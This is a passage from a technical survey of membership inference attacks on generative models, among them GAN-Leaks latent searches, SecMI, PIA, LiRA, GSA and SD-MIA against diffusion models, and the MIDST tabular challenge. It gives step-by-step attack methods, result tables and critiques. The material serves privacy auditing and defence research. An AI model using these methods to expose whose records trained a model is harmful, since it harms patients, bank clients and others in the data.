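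| Dataset | Single accuracy | Set accuracy | Rough AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70.1% | 100% | 0.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 56.9% | 98.5% | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 100% | above 0.99 |

The CIFAR-10 model was a different network from the digit model and trained for 1,200 epochs rather than 300, so it had far more opportunity to memorise. The results therefore don't establish that color photographs are inherently more exposed than digits.

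On the same CIFAR-10 model, the Monte Carlo attack had a single accuracy of 51.8%. It drew samples from random latent codes, very few of which would decode to anything close to a particular photograph. The reconstruction attack gets a suitable code directly from the encoder.

Single accuracy alone overstates the benefit of stronger dropout. When half the neurons stayed active during training, single accuracy on the digits fell from 70% to 54%, but set accuracy was still 86%.

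A weakness of the score is that some records are easy for any autoencoder to reconstruct. A digit 1 is little more than a line, so a non-member 1 could have a lower error than a member 8. Subtracting the error of a reference VAE should correct for this, as calibration does in GAN-Leaks.

### Searching for the latent code by gradient

An attacker with a GAN's generator, or with a VAE's decoder alone, has no encoder to supply the latent code. The white-box attack in GAN-Leaks searches for it instead. Like the partial black-box version, it looks for the code $z$ whose output $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, but it can use the generator's weights to work out how to improve each guess:

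1. Choose a starting code.
2. Generate $G(z)$ and compute its distance $L$ from $x$.
3. Work backwards through the generator to get the gradient of $L$ with respect to $z$.
4. Change $z$ to reduce the distance, and repeat up to 1,000 times.
5. Use the negative of the final distance as the membership score.

For faces, $L$ is the three-part distance from the partial black-box attack, so the gradient also has three parts:

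$$\nabla_z L = 2J^{\top}\big(G(z) - x\big) + 0.2\,\nabla_z L_{\text{lpips}} + 0.004\,\big(\|z\|^2 - d\big)\,z$$

The matrix $J$ records how each pixel changes with each entry of the code, so the pixel term moves the colors towards those of $x$. The LPIPS term does the same for features such as texture, and the last term moves the code's squared length towards $d$, the number of entries.

Chen and colleagues found that the pixel term alone usually gave a reasonable match but left some faces blurred, and that more searches succeeded when they added the other two terms. For hospital records and location logs they used only the squared difference, so no term kept the latent codes within their usual range.

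The attack separates members from non-members if training moved the generator's output closer to the members. In a plain GAN this effect is indirect, because the generator learns about the training data only through the discriminator. That probably explains why the membership signal is much weaker in the generator than in the discriminator.

### L-BFGS and the starting point

Plain gradient descent moves $z$ by a fixed multiple of the gradient at each step, so it tends to zigzag when the distance changes steeply in some directions and slowly in others. Newton's method avoids this by using second derivatives, but a code of 512 numbers has a table of 262,144 of them, which would need recomputing at every step. L-BFGS approximates the effect of that table using the last few steps and the changes in gradient they produced. It then takes longer steps in directions where the slope changes slowly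 and shorter ones where it changes quickly.

Chen and colleagues compared L-BFGS with Adam and RMSProp, two common optimisers for training neural networks, on faces generated by PGGAN. L-BFGS converged fastest and had no learning rate to tune. They also report that the white-box search needs much less computation than the partial black-box search.

The distance can have many local minima, which are codes that no small change improves even though a much better code exists elsewhere. The result therefore depends on the starting point. Chen and colleagues tried three:

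- **The mean code.** This is all zeros for a standard Gaussian. The length penalty has no gradient there, so the other two terms determine the first move.
- **A random code.**
- **The nearest neighbour.** The attacker generates a batch of samples and starts from the code of the one closest to $x$.

The first and third generally worked better than a random start. The final attack runs the search from both and keeps the closer match.

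### Checking that the search works

A search that gets stuck returns a large distance for a member, as it would for a record the generator had never learned, so a bad optimiser can make a leaky model look private. Suppose the true smallest distances separated members from non-members perfectly, for an AUC of 1. If the search failed on a random half of the records and gave them all the same large distance, the AUC would drop to 0.625. The white-box attack in GAN-Leaks had an AUC of only 0.55 on the DCGAN faces, and without a further check, either the model or the search could be the reason.

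Chen and colleagues tested the search for latent codes on images that the generator itself had made. Each of these images has a latent code that reproduces it exactly, so a perfect search would reduce the distance between the image and its reconstruction to zero. They counted a search as successful if the distance fell below 0.01, at which point they could see no difference between the two.

| Generator | Successful searches |
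|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99.89% |
| PGGAN | 99.83% |
| WGAN-GP | 99.55% |
| VAEGAN | 99.25% |

This rules out a broken optimiser as the reason for the low AUCs on faces. It doesn't prove that the search finds the best code for a real photograph, which is harder because the generator usually can't reproduce the photograph exactly. An auditor could also repeat the search for each real record from several more starting codes. If the final distances often differ, the search is unreliable for those records. Another useful control is to attack a model deliberately overfitted to a few dozen records, where a working attack should have an AUC near 1.

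### Training an encoder instead of searching

*An Auto-Encoder based Membership Inference Attack against Generative Adversarial Network* replaces the separate search for each record's code with an encoder that the attacker trains once. The attacker generates 12,800 samples and, with the generator's weights frozen, trains the encoder to turn each sample into a code from which the generator can rebuild it. The attacker then passes the suspect records through the encoder and generator and labels those with the lowest reconstruction error as members. This is close to the reconstruction attack on VAEs, except that the attacker has to supply the encoder.

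In tests on images of digits, clothes and faces, with up to 4,096 training images, the paper reports that the encoder attack was about 19% more accurate on average than the GAN-Leaks search. It was also faster for more than 512 suspect records, because most of its computation goes into training the encoder. The discriminator attack was more accurate than the encoder attack. Against one GAN trained on digits, the encoder attack did no better than guessing once the training set exceeded about 15,000 images.

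Surprisingly, an encoder beats a search that minimises the distance directly, possibly because the search also finds good matches for non-members. The encoder has trained only on generated samples, so it may choose good codes for members, which resemble those samples, and poor codes for other records. If so, the encoder's mistakes help the attack, and a method that reconstructs records more closely doesn't always give a better membership score.

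## Attacks on diffusion models

A diffusion model trains directly on noisy copies of its training records, unlike a GAN's generator, which never receives them. Its error in predicting the noise can therefore serve as a membership score.

An attacker who has only generated samples does much worse. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, tested older attacks on a DDPM, the standard diffusion model for images, trained on half of CIFAR-10. The Monte Carlo attack and the black-box version of GAN-Leaks were right about 51% of the time on a balanced test. The generated images were barely closer to the members (Fréchet Inception Distance 9.66) than to the held-out images (9.85).

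### Adding noise and measuring the error

The basic attack on a record $x$ takes four steps:

1. Choose a timestep $t$.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mix it with the record in the proportions for that timestep.
3. Enter the noisy record and $t$ into the network, which predicts the noise.
4. Use the negative of the squared error as the membership score.

$$s_t(x) = -\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\big)\big\|^2$$

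The attack's success depends heavily on the timestep. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, measured the loss at steps from 1 to 1,000, and found that attacks worked best between steps 50 and 300. They suspect that with very little noise, the prediction is easy whether or not the model trained on the image, and that with too much noise, it is hard in both cases. In the standard DDPM schedule, the input is 0.99 times the image plus 0.17 times the noise at step 50, and 0.63 times the image plus 0.78 times the noise at step 300. At step 1,000, the image's factor is only 0.006.

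Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, found the same pattern in two diffusion models that generate tables. The figures are AUCs for the basic attack:

| Timestep | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM (single tables) | 0.654 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.500 |
| ClavaDDPM (linked tables) | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.617 | 0.612 | 0.579 | 0.500 |

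*White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that the best diffusion step to attack differed between models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MS-COCO, so an attacker can't just copy it from another paper. On ImageNet and MS-COCO, the losses of members and non-members overlapped heavily even at the best of the ten steps tested.

The AUC also depends on the random noise. Wu and colleagues tried 1,000 fixed draws, and the AUCs ranged from chance to moderately good. Using the best draw for each model raised the average AUC on TabDDPM at step 50 from 0.670 to 0.726. But finding the best draw requires knowing which records are members, so 0.726 overstates what a real attacker could achieve this way. Averaging the error over several draws is a safer way to reduce the effect of luck.

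### SecMI and PIA: replacing random noise with the model's own prediction

SecMI, the attack by Duan and colleagues, avoids random noise altogether. It uses DDIM, a deterministic way to run a diffusion model forwards and backwards:

1. Start with the record and add the noise that the network itself predicts, step by step, until timestep $t$. Call the result $\tilde{x}_t$.
2. Move one step further to $\tilde{x}_{t+1}$.
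3. Use the network to remove noise and go back one step.
4. Measure the squared distance between the result and $\tilde{x}_t$. A small distance counts as evidence of membership.

Duan and colleagues call this distance the t-error. Substituting the DDIM formulas into it gives

$$\text{t-error} = c_t^2\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t, t) - \epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_{t+1}, t+1)\big\|^2$$

where $c_t$ depends only on the noise schedule and is the same for every record. SecMI therefore ranks records by how much the network's noise prediction changes between neighbouring timesteps. If the two predictions were identical, the step back would exactly undo the step forward.

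Duan and colleagues trained a DDPM on a random half of each of four image collections and used the other half as non-members. They ran the attack at step 100, moving ten timesteps at a time, which takes about 12 network queries per image. In a stronger version, they trained an image classifier on the pixel-by-pixel errors.

| Training images | SecMI, AUC | SecMI, TPR at 1% FPR | With classifier, AUC | With classifier, TPR at 1% FPR |
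|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 9.1% | 0.951 | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.868 | 9.3% | 0.940 | 30.2% |
| STL-10, unlabeled | 0.881 | 10.9% | 0.950 | 26.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.894 | 12.7% | 0.956 | 29.8% |

The target models are small and were trained for many epochs. The classifier also needs a lot of inside knowledge, because it was trained on 20% of the target's own members and non-members (5,000 of each for CIFAR-10). An attacker without known members can use only the simple version, which has a high AUC but detects only about one in ten members at an FPR of 1%.

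Training on randomly flipped images offered some protection. Without the flips, SecMI's AUC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.881 to about 0.96. (The paper lists 0.964 as the accuracy and 0.912 as the AUC, but an AUC that low is impossible at that accuracy, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

PIA, short for Proximal Initialization Attack, is simpler. *An Efficient Membership Inference Attack for the Diffusion Model by Proximal Initialization* (2023) describes an attack that enters the clean record at timestep 0, takes the network's noise prediction, and uses that prediction as the noise in the basic attack:

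$$R_t(x) = \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x, 0) - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x,0),\; t\big)\big\|_p$$

Here $p$ sets the type of distance, and a small $R_t$ counts as evidence of membership. The attack needs two queries per record, compared with SecMI's 12. *Enhancing Membership Inference Attacks on Diffusion Models from a Frequency-Domain Perspective* (2025) puts the basic attack, SecMI and PIA into one framework, in which each compares an initial noise with a predicted one. *MGE* (2026) describes an attack that extracts training images and uses PIA's score to guide the extraction, because PIA is fast and reasonably accurate.

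SecMI and PIA don't need gradients, but the attacker must be able to run the model on a record at a chosen timestep and see its prediction. Duan and colleagues concede that commercial image services rarely allow this. Anyone can do it with a model whose weights are public.

### Likelihood ratios from shadow models

Like calibration in GAN-Leaks, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) corrects for pictures that are hard for any model. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues run it as follows:

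1. Train shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them have trained on any given picture.
2. Compute the picture's error under every shadow model.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the errors from models that trained on it, and another to the errors from models that did not.
4. Compute the error under the target model and see which distribution makes it more likely.

The score is the ratio of the two densities:

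$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}\big(\ell(x);\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}}\big)}{\mathcal{N}\big(\ell(x);\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}}\big)}$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the error under the target model. On CIFAR-10, with the error measured at step 100, the attack had a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that would correspond to an AUC of about 0.98. Averaging the errors over several draws of noise and over flipped copies of the picture raised the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 7% to 44%.

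The pictures that were easiest to identify looked very unlike the rest of CIFAR-10. The hardest all had an exact duplicate in the dataset. Shadow models trained "without" one of these pictures may still have trained on its duplicate, and in that case the attack compares two nearly identical situations.

As training continued and image quality improved, the attack's TPR at an FPR of 1% rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues worry that stronger future models may be even less private. But the better models in this experiment had also made more passes over the same images, so the results don't separate the effect of quality from that of repetition. A large model that produces better images after a single pass might leak much less.

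The main obstacle is cost. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) describes shadow models as too expensive in practice for a model as large as Stable Diffusion. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues estimate that training even one large diffusion model costs millions of dollars. LiRA's results therefore come from small models and provide little evidence of how well anyone could attack a commercial one.

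### Gradients, and a defence that skips timesteps

GSA, the attack in *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, uses the gradient of the prediction error rather than the error itself, which is a single number. The gradient describes how training on a record would change each weight in the network. Two records with the same error can have very different gradients, so gradients give the attacker more information than the error alone. The attacker computes gradient features for known members and non-members of shadow models' training sets, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to the target model.

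Guo and colleagues compared GSA with SecMI on small DDPMs, with and without their defence, Adaptive Diffusion Freezing, which they released in September 2026. The defence divides the training set into ten subsets and, by default, skips three of them at each timestep. A record skipped at one timestep still contributes at others. To choose which subsets to skip at each timestep, the developer first trains normally for five epochs and records the timesteps at which each subset's error falls fastest, on the theory that fast learning leads to memorisation.

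Each cell gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The SecMI results are for the version without a classifier.

| Training images | SecMI, undefended | SecMI, defended | GSA, undefended | GSA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.737, 3.3% | 0.553, 1.2% | 0.858, 23.9% | 0.622, 3.4% |
| STL-10, unlabeled | 0.664, 2.8% | 0.577, 1.6% | 0.821, 14.5% | 0.636, 3.3% |
| CelebA | 0.565, 1.8% | 0.510, 1.1% | 0.627, 2.8% | 0.524, 1.1% |
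| Aerial photographs (NWPU-RESISC45) | 0.620, 1.0% | 0.505, 1.0% | 0.709, 6.1% | 0.534, 1.3% |

GSA was the stronger attack on every undefended model, most clearly at the low false-positive rate. The defence lowered every AUC without making the images worse. On CIFAR-10 the FID was 17.7 with the defence and 18.2 without it. Simple weight regularisation reduced GSA's AUC further, to 0.559, but raised the FID to 27.2.

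The table probably makes the defence look somewhat stronger than it is at its default setting. In a separate test with several random divisions of the data, SecMI's AUC on the defended CIFAR-10 model was between 0.611 and 0.617, well above the 0.553 in the table, which may use a setting that skips more data. Guo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows which subsets skipped which timesteps. GSA was more successful with this knowledge, but still less successful than on the undefended model.

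A larger doubt is that the defence was tested on models with an FID of 18, which is poor for CIFAR-10. The models of Carlini, Hayes and colleagues scored below 3.5. The tested models' poor quality may explain why SecMI had an AUC of only 0.737 on the undefended model, compared with 0.881 in the tests by Duan and colleagues. Attacks grow stronger as training continues, so the defence still needs to be tested on fully trained models. Unlike differential privacy, it offers no guarantee against better attacks.

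### Fine-tuned and pre-trained image generators

Researchers have attacked Stable Diffusion both in its original form and after fine-tuning on a small dataset. In the table, "LAION-MI" is a test set designed to match members and non-members from the same web collection.

| Target | Members tested | Attack | AUC | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned | Pokémon images | SecMI | 0.891 | 7.2% at 1% FPR |
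| Stable Diffusion v1.4, fine-tuned | MS-COCO | SecMI | 0.875 | 14.0% at 1% FPR |
| Stable Diffusion 3, fine-tuned | MS-COCO | SecMI | 0.519 | not given |
| Stable Diffusion 3, fine-tuned | MS-COCO | GSA | 0.682 | not given |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, original | LAION, with MS-COCO as non-members | SecMI | 0.707 | 18.5% at 1% FPR |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, original | LAION-MI | SecMI | 0.555 | 5.1% at 5% FPR |
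| Stable Diffusion v1.4, original | LAION-MI | SD-MIA | 0.662 | 15.8% at 5% FPR |

Fine-tuning alone doesn't guarantee a high AUC. SecMI was very successful against an older model that Duan and colleagues fine-tuned on MS-COCO for 150,000 steps, but it was close to guessing against Guo and colleagues' Stable Diffusion 3 model. GSA still worked on the Stable Diffusion 3 model, so the low SecMI score did not mean the model was safe.

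Captions also affect attacks on these models because they guide the noise prediction. On the older MS-COCO model, leaving out the caption lowered SecMI's AUC from 0.875 to 0.720. Using captions generated by BLIP, another AI model, raised it to 0.820, so an attacker who has only the image loses relatively little.

SecMI's AUC of 0.707 against the original Stable Diffusion was measured on members and non-members from different sources. On matched test sets, its AUC falls to about 0.52–0.56, consistent with Liang and You's finding that attacks weaken on fair test sets.

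### Comparing a picture with what the model generates

SD-MIA, which Qi and colleagues published in May 2026, needs only the ability to enter captions and see the resulting images. It assumes that a model has tied a member's caption so closely to its picture that slightly different captions still produce something similar. The attack works as follows:

1. Take the suspect picture's caption, or generate one.
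2. Have a language model rewrite it in three ways: different wording, a different artistic style, and different content. "A cat on a chair" might become "a cat sitting on a chair", an oil painting of the cat, or a dog on a sofa.
3. Generate ten images from each caption.
4. Measure how closely each image and its description match the suspect picture, and average the best matches.
5. Subtract the same measure for the original caption. The smaller the loss of similarity, the stronger the evidence of membership.

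Keeping only the best matches helps because generation is random, and even a memorised picture may appear in only a few of the attempts.

On LAION-MI, SD-MIA had AUCs of about 0.66 against three early versions of Stable Diffusion. The basic attack, SecMI and PIA had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.56, even though they use the model's internal predictions. An older black-box attack, which uses the model to generate variations of the suspect picture and measures how similar they are, reached about 0.60. At an FPR of 5%, SD-MIA found between 14% and 17% of members. Qi and colleagues don't report its TPR at an FPR of 1% for these models.

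The captions in LAION-MI may have affected these figures. The non-members' captions are machine translations, so they may describe their pictures less well or be affected differently by rewriting. Either could produce a difference unrelated to training. Qi and colleagues checked for bias with a classifier on image features, which would not detect a problem in the captions. However, when they replaced the original captions with generated ones, the attack became only slightly weaker on average, so translation probably doesn't explain the whole result.

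Combining 30 pictures raised the AUC above 0.95. That is plausible, since 30 independent scores, each with an AUC of 0.66, would give a combined AUC of about 0.99. But combining pictures also magnifies any bias in the test set. If a difference in captions produced an AUC of 0.55 per picture, 30 pictures would give about 0.75 without any membership signal.

Qi and colleagues also report success against the closed models DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. These tests use FlickrMIA-25, in which members and non-members differ in source and date. The developers have not published their training data, so the membership labels are guesses.

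Liu and colleagues use a similar comparison for music. They generate a track from the suspect track's caption and train a classifier on pairs of original and generated audio. Only their non-members are synthetic, and the results strengthen the suspicion that the classifier detects this difference. Of the five audio encoders they tested, the one chosen to capture low-level acoustic artifacts did best, with an average accuracy of 97.7%, while one trained on musical structure reached only 78.3%. An AI model also rated the similarity of 100 member pairs and 100 non-member pairs on a scale of 0 to 10. The averages were 7.44 and 6.94, a small gap for such an accurate attack. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the signal may depend on how they made the non-members.

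### The MIDST challenge on synthetic bank records

Diffusion models for tabular data allow a cleaner test because they are small enough to retrain many times. The MIDST challenge, held with the SaTML conference in 2025, invited researchers to attack such models. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71 participants made more than 700 submissions.

The organisers trained each model on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank's records. For each type of model, they gave participants 30 shadow models or their synthetic output, along with the full training sets. They then ranked the attacks on 20 new models, using equal numbers of members and non-members from the same source. Black-box participants received only the synthetic tables, while white-box participants also received the models.

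The team of Wu and colleagues won all four tracks. The last column again assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread.

| Track | Winning TPR at 10% FPR | Runner-up | Rough AUC of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% | 0.80 |
| White-box, linked tables | 35% | none clearly above chance | 0.74 |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% | 0.67 |
| Black-box, linked tables | 23% | 20% | 0.65 |

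SecMI did hardly better than guessing on these models, while the basic attack, which measures error with one fixed draw of noise, had an AUC of up to 0.670. The winning white-box attack combined many such errors. For single tables, it measured each record's error with 300 draws of noise at each of seven timesteps, and a small neural network turned the 2,100 numbers into one score. The team trained the network on records from 20 of the shadow models and tested it on the other ten. In the team's own tests, the attack's AUC was 0.787 for single tables and 0.720 for linked ones.

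For the black-box tracks, the team trained its own diffusion model on the synthetic table and attacked that model instead. This recovered some of the membership signal, but releasing only the synthetic data would have exposed far fewer transactions than releasing the model too.

The attackers had dozens of training sets from the same bank and a generator of the same design, which an outsider would usually lack. A bank auditing its own release would have both, so the results are a reasonable guide to what such an audit could find. However, the challenge used a false positive rate of 10%, at which many of the records flagged as members would not be members.

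The scores also refer to single transactions rather than clients. The full dataset has about a million transactions from some 5,300 clients, so a random sample of 20,000 contains nearly four per client on average. The same client's transactions can appear among both the members and the non-members. An attacker could combine the scores of all of a client's transactions to infer whether the bank had used any of them, but the challenge did not test this.

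## How training set size, model type and access change AUC

AUCs from different papers are hard to compare because the papers usually differ in data, model, attack and choice of non-members. Experiments that change one of these at a time are more informative. GAN-Leaks (Chen et al.) reports a broad set of such experiments, varying the number of training records, the type of generator and the attacker's access.

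### From 64 training records to 20,000

The table gives AUCs for the uncalibrated nearest-sample attack, which uses 20,000 generated samples and nothing else. The faces are split by photograph.

| Generator and data | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, CelebA faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 (20,000) |
| WGAN-GP, CelebA faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.51 (20,000) |
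| WGAN-GP, hospital records | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.52 (8,192) |
| MedGAN, hospital records | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.51 (8,192) |
| WGAN-GP, Instagram check-ins | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 (10,000) |

The attack is almost perfect when the GAN is trained on 256 faces, but barely better than guessing when it is trained on 20,000. Chen and colleagues explain that a GAN can memorise a small training set but has to learn general patterns from a large one.

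The number of samples per training record also falls along each row, from about 312 with 64 faces to one with 20,000. This probably isn't the main reason for the decline in AUC, because the white-box attack searches for the closest output directly and weakens almost as fast. Its AUC on PGGAN was 0.95 with 1,024 faces, 0.83 with 2,048 and 0.62 with 4,096.

Training length is a more serious complication. In a related experiment on PGGAN, Chen and colleagues kept the number of training iterations fixed. If they did the same here, training used each face in the set of 64 about 312 times as often as each face in the set of 20,000. A developer who collects ten times as much data and trains ten times as long may therefore get less protection than the table suggests.

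MedGAN looks safe from the nearest-sample attack at almost every training set size, but not from the white-box attack. With 512 training records, the nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 0.54 and the white-box attack had an AUC of 0.72.

More training data also did little to stop the discriminator from memorising. For WGAN-GP trained on 8,192 hospital records, the calibrated attacks had AUCs of 0.56 with samples and 0.59 with the generator's weights, but the discriminator attack still had an AUC of 0.98. On 10,000 check-in logs, the three AUCs were 0.56, 0.57 and 0.93.

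Chen and colleagues' results vary too much to support a single training set size below which membership privacy fails. With 4,096 hospital records, the calibrated attack on generated samples had an AUC of 0.67 for WGAN-GP and 0.52 for MedGAN. The researchers nevertheless warn that membership privacy is very likely to fail when a GAN is trained on fewer than about 10,000 records.

### Intensive-care records and a threshold of 500

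Zhumagambetov and colleagues propose a much lower threshold. They trained four types of generator on intensive-care stays. Each stay had nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, at 288 points in time. The non-members were other patients' stays from the same database. The table gives the Monte Carlo attack's AUC, based on 20,000 synthetic records.

| Generator | 25 stays | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
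|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-TS (diffusion model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| KoVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GHOSTS (GAN) | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| HALO (language model) | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

With 25 members and 25 non-members, the AUC from random guessing has a standard error of about 0.08, so chance could explain the GHOSTS and HALO results at that size, but not the Diffusion-TS results. The synthetic records from Diffusion-TS were also much closer to the training stays than to the held-out ones.

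Zhumagambetov and colleagues report that every attack they tried did no better than chance when the generator was trained on more than 500 stays, but HALO is a slight exception. When HALO was trained on 8,000 stays, the nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 0.53, which is about six standard errors above chance, so the average leak is tiny but unlikely to be luck.

Some of the attacks were also too weak to support the conclusion. The researchers tested each attack by giving it the real training data in place of synthetic data, which should make membership obvious. One version of DOMIAS did no better than guessing, and a classifier-based attack failed with 250 or more records. The Monte Carlo and plain nearest-sample attacks passed, so their results deserve more weight.

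The plain version of the nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 1.00 against Diffusion-TS with 100 training stays, but another implementation had an AUC of 0.50. The second one uses $e^{-\text{distance}}$ as the score, which shouldn't change the order of the records. The distances were probably so large that the computer rounded almost every score to zero, leaving the records tied.

The threshold of 500 applies to hospitals that publish only synthetic records, since the study excluded white-box attacks. Even for those hospitals, it doesn't apply to other generators. In GAN-Leaks, an attack that used only generated samples had an AUC of 0.81 against a WGAN-GP trained on 1,024 hospital records. Zhumagambetov and colleagues also caution that the threshold may differ for other datasets.

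The study found that attacks calibrated with reference records from a separate database of US hospitals worked about as well as those calibrated with records from the target's own database.

### The same generators at different levels of access

In the next table, the training set is always 20,000 CelebA photographs and only the access varies. The three calibrated rows are versions of the same attack. These AUCs appear to come from the easier split by person, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures by training set size.

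| Access and attack | PGGAN | WGAN-GP | DCGAN | VAEGAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, Monte Carlo | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Samples, basic LOGAN attack | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Samples, calibrated nearest sample | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Chosen latent codes, calibrated | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Generator weights, calibrated | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
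| Full model | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The full-model attack uses the discriminator for the four GANs and the reconstruction error for the VAE. For PGGAN, publishing the generator's weights raises the AUC from 0.54 to 0.68, and also publishing the discriminator raises it to 0.91. An attacker can learn little about membership from DCGAN's generator, even with access to its weights, but a lot from its discriminator.

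On VAEGAN and the VAE, the full-model attacks had lower AUCs than the white-box attack on the generator, which may be because the full-model attacks in this comparison aren't calibrated. An attacker with the full model can also run the white-box attack, so full access can't reduce the leak. Such an attacker can therefore reach an AUC of at least 0.94 on the VAE, even though the full-model attack reached only 0.90.

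Without a reference model, Chen and colleagues' nearest-sample attack had an AUC at most 0.01 above the Monte Carlo attack's on each of the four GANs. They say this sample-only attack consistently beats the Monte Carlo attack, but the version in the table also uses a reference model.

### Ties in the Monte Carlo attack

Ties could explain a gap that small. Chen and colleagues used the median rule for the radius, which gives half the tested records a score of zero. If the counts for the other half carry no extra information, the attack knows only whether a record is in the near half or the far half. For normally distributed distances with equal spread, that changes the AUC to

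$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{halves}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{distance}})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

PGGAN's uncalibrated AUC falls from 0.53 to 0.52, which matches its Monte Carlo AUC. The loss is about half as large if the counts rank the near half as well as distance would. Ties therefore probably lower the Monte Carlo attack's AUC here, but by no more than about 0.01. They may not explain the whole difference between the two attacks, because one measures distance with 120 principal components and the other with raw pixels.

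The two attacks can be compared more directly in the intensive-care study because both used the same 40 components. Against Diffusion-TS trained on 250 stays, the nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 0.60 and the Monte Carlo attack had an AUC of 0.57, exactly the drop that the formula predicts. The Monte Carlo AUCs settled at 0.50 for large training sets, so the software, unlike the printed formula, must have counted each tie as half.

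### Models trained to reconstruct their data

With the generator's weights, the attack had an AUC of 0.94 on the VAE and 0.76 on VAEGAN, compared with 0.55 to 0.68 on the other GANs. Both models train partly on reconstruction error. For a decoder $G$ and an encoder distribution $q(z \mid x)$,

$$\min_z \|x - G(z)\|^2 \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\,\|x - G(z)\|^2$$

The left side is the pixel distance that the white-box attack measures, and the right side is the reconstruction error. Training reduces that error for members, which lowers an upper bound on the distance. A plain GAN is trained without a reconstruction term, so this does not apply to it.

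Random samples show little of this exposure because few random latent codes are close to the one for a particular face. The calibrated nearest-sample attack had an AUC of 0.54 on both the VAE and PGGAN. When the attacker could choose the codes, the AUC rose to 0.73 on the VAE but only 0.58 on PGGAN. Letting users control the latent code is therefore much riskier for a VAE than for a GAN, at least on this evidence from one model of each type.

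Diffusion-TS may leak for a similar reason. It predicts the clean record at each step, while the standard diffusion model predicts the noise. But the intensive-care study didn't test a version of Diffusion-TS that predicts noise, so the model's weakness with small training sets could have another cause.

### Why better samples can raise the AUC

Blur in a generator's samples increases their distance from members and non-members alike, which makes it harder to detect that members are slightly closer. This is consistent with the near-chance results on the two GANs with the least realistic faces. Blur is less of a problem for an attacker who has the model's weights, and that attacker did best against VAEGAN.

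A generator can also score well on quality by memorising. One that copied its training records would produce perfectly realistic data, and a classifier trained on the copies would do as well as one trained on the originals.

*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found, for tabular data, that the generators with the best data quality leaked the most. It tested nine types of generator on 48 datasets, using attacks that had only the synthetic samples or, in some cases, reference data as well, and kept the highest AUC for each synthetic table. RealTabFormer, which is based on a language model, averaged 0.594, and the diffusion-based TabSyn averaged 0.569. Two older generators, TVAE (an autoencoder) and CTGAN (a GAN), averaged 0.551 and 0.544, so the autoencoder was only slightly more exposed than the GAN when the attacker had no access to the model.

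All these figures are inflated because each keeps only the best of many attacks. A dataset of 1,000 rows left 800 for training, 100 as non-members and 100 as reference data. With only 100 non-members, the best of ten independent attacks that guess at random would have an average AUC of about 0.55. With 10,000 rows, the average would be 0.52. The actual attacks aren't independent, so the true inflation is smaller, but an average of 0.54 could still be mostly luck. The ranking of the generators is more reliable because they were all tested on the same datasets.

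The same bias affects the finding that smaller training sets leak more. Ward and colleagues report a correlation of −0.24 between training set size and the highest AUC. Some of that correlation would appear even if no generator leaked, since smaller datasets also had fewer non-members. Publishing two or three times as many synthetic records changed AUC only slightly.

### An AUC of 0.77 from 100 synthetic records

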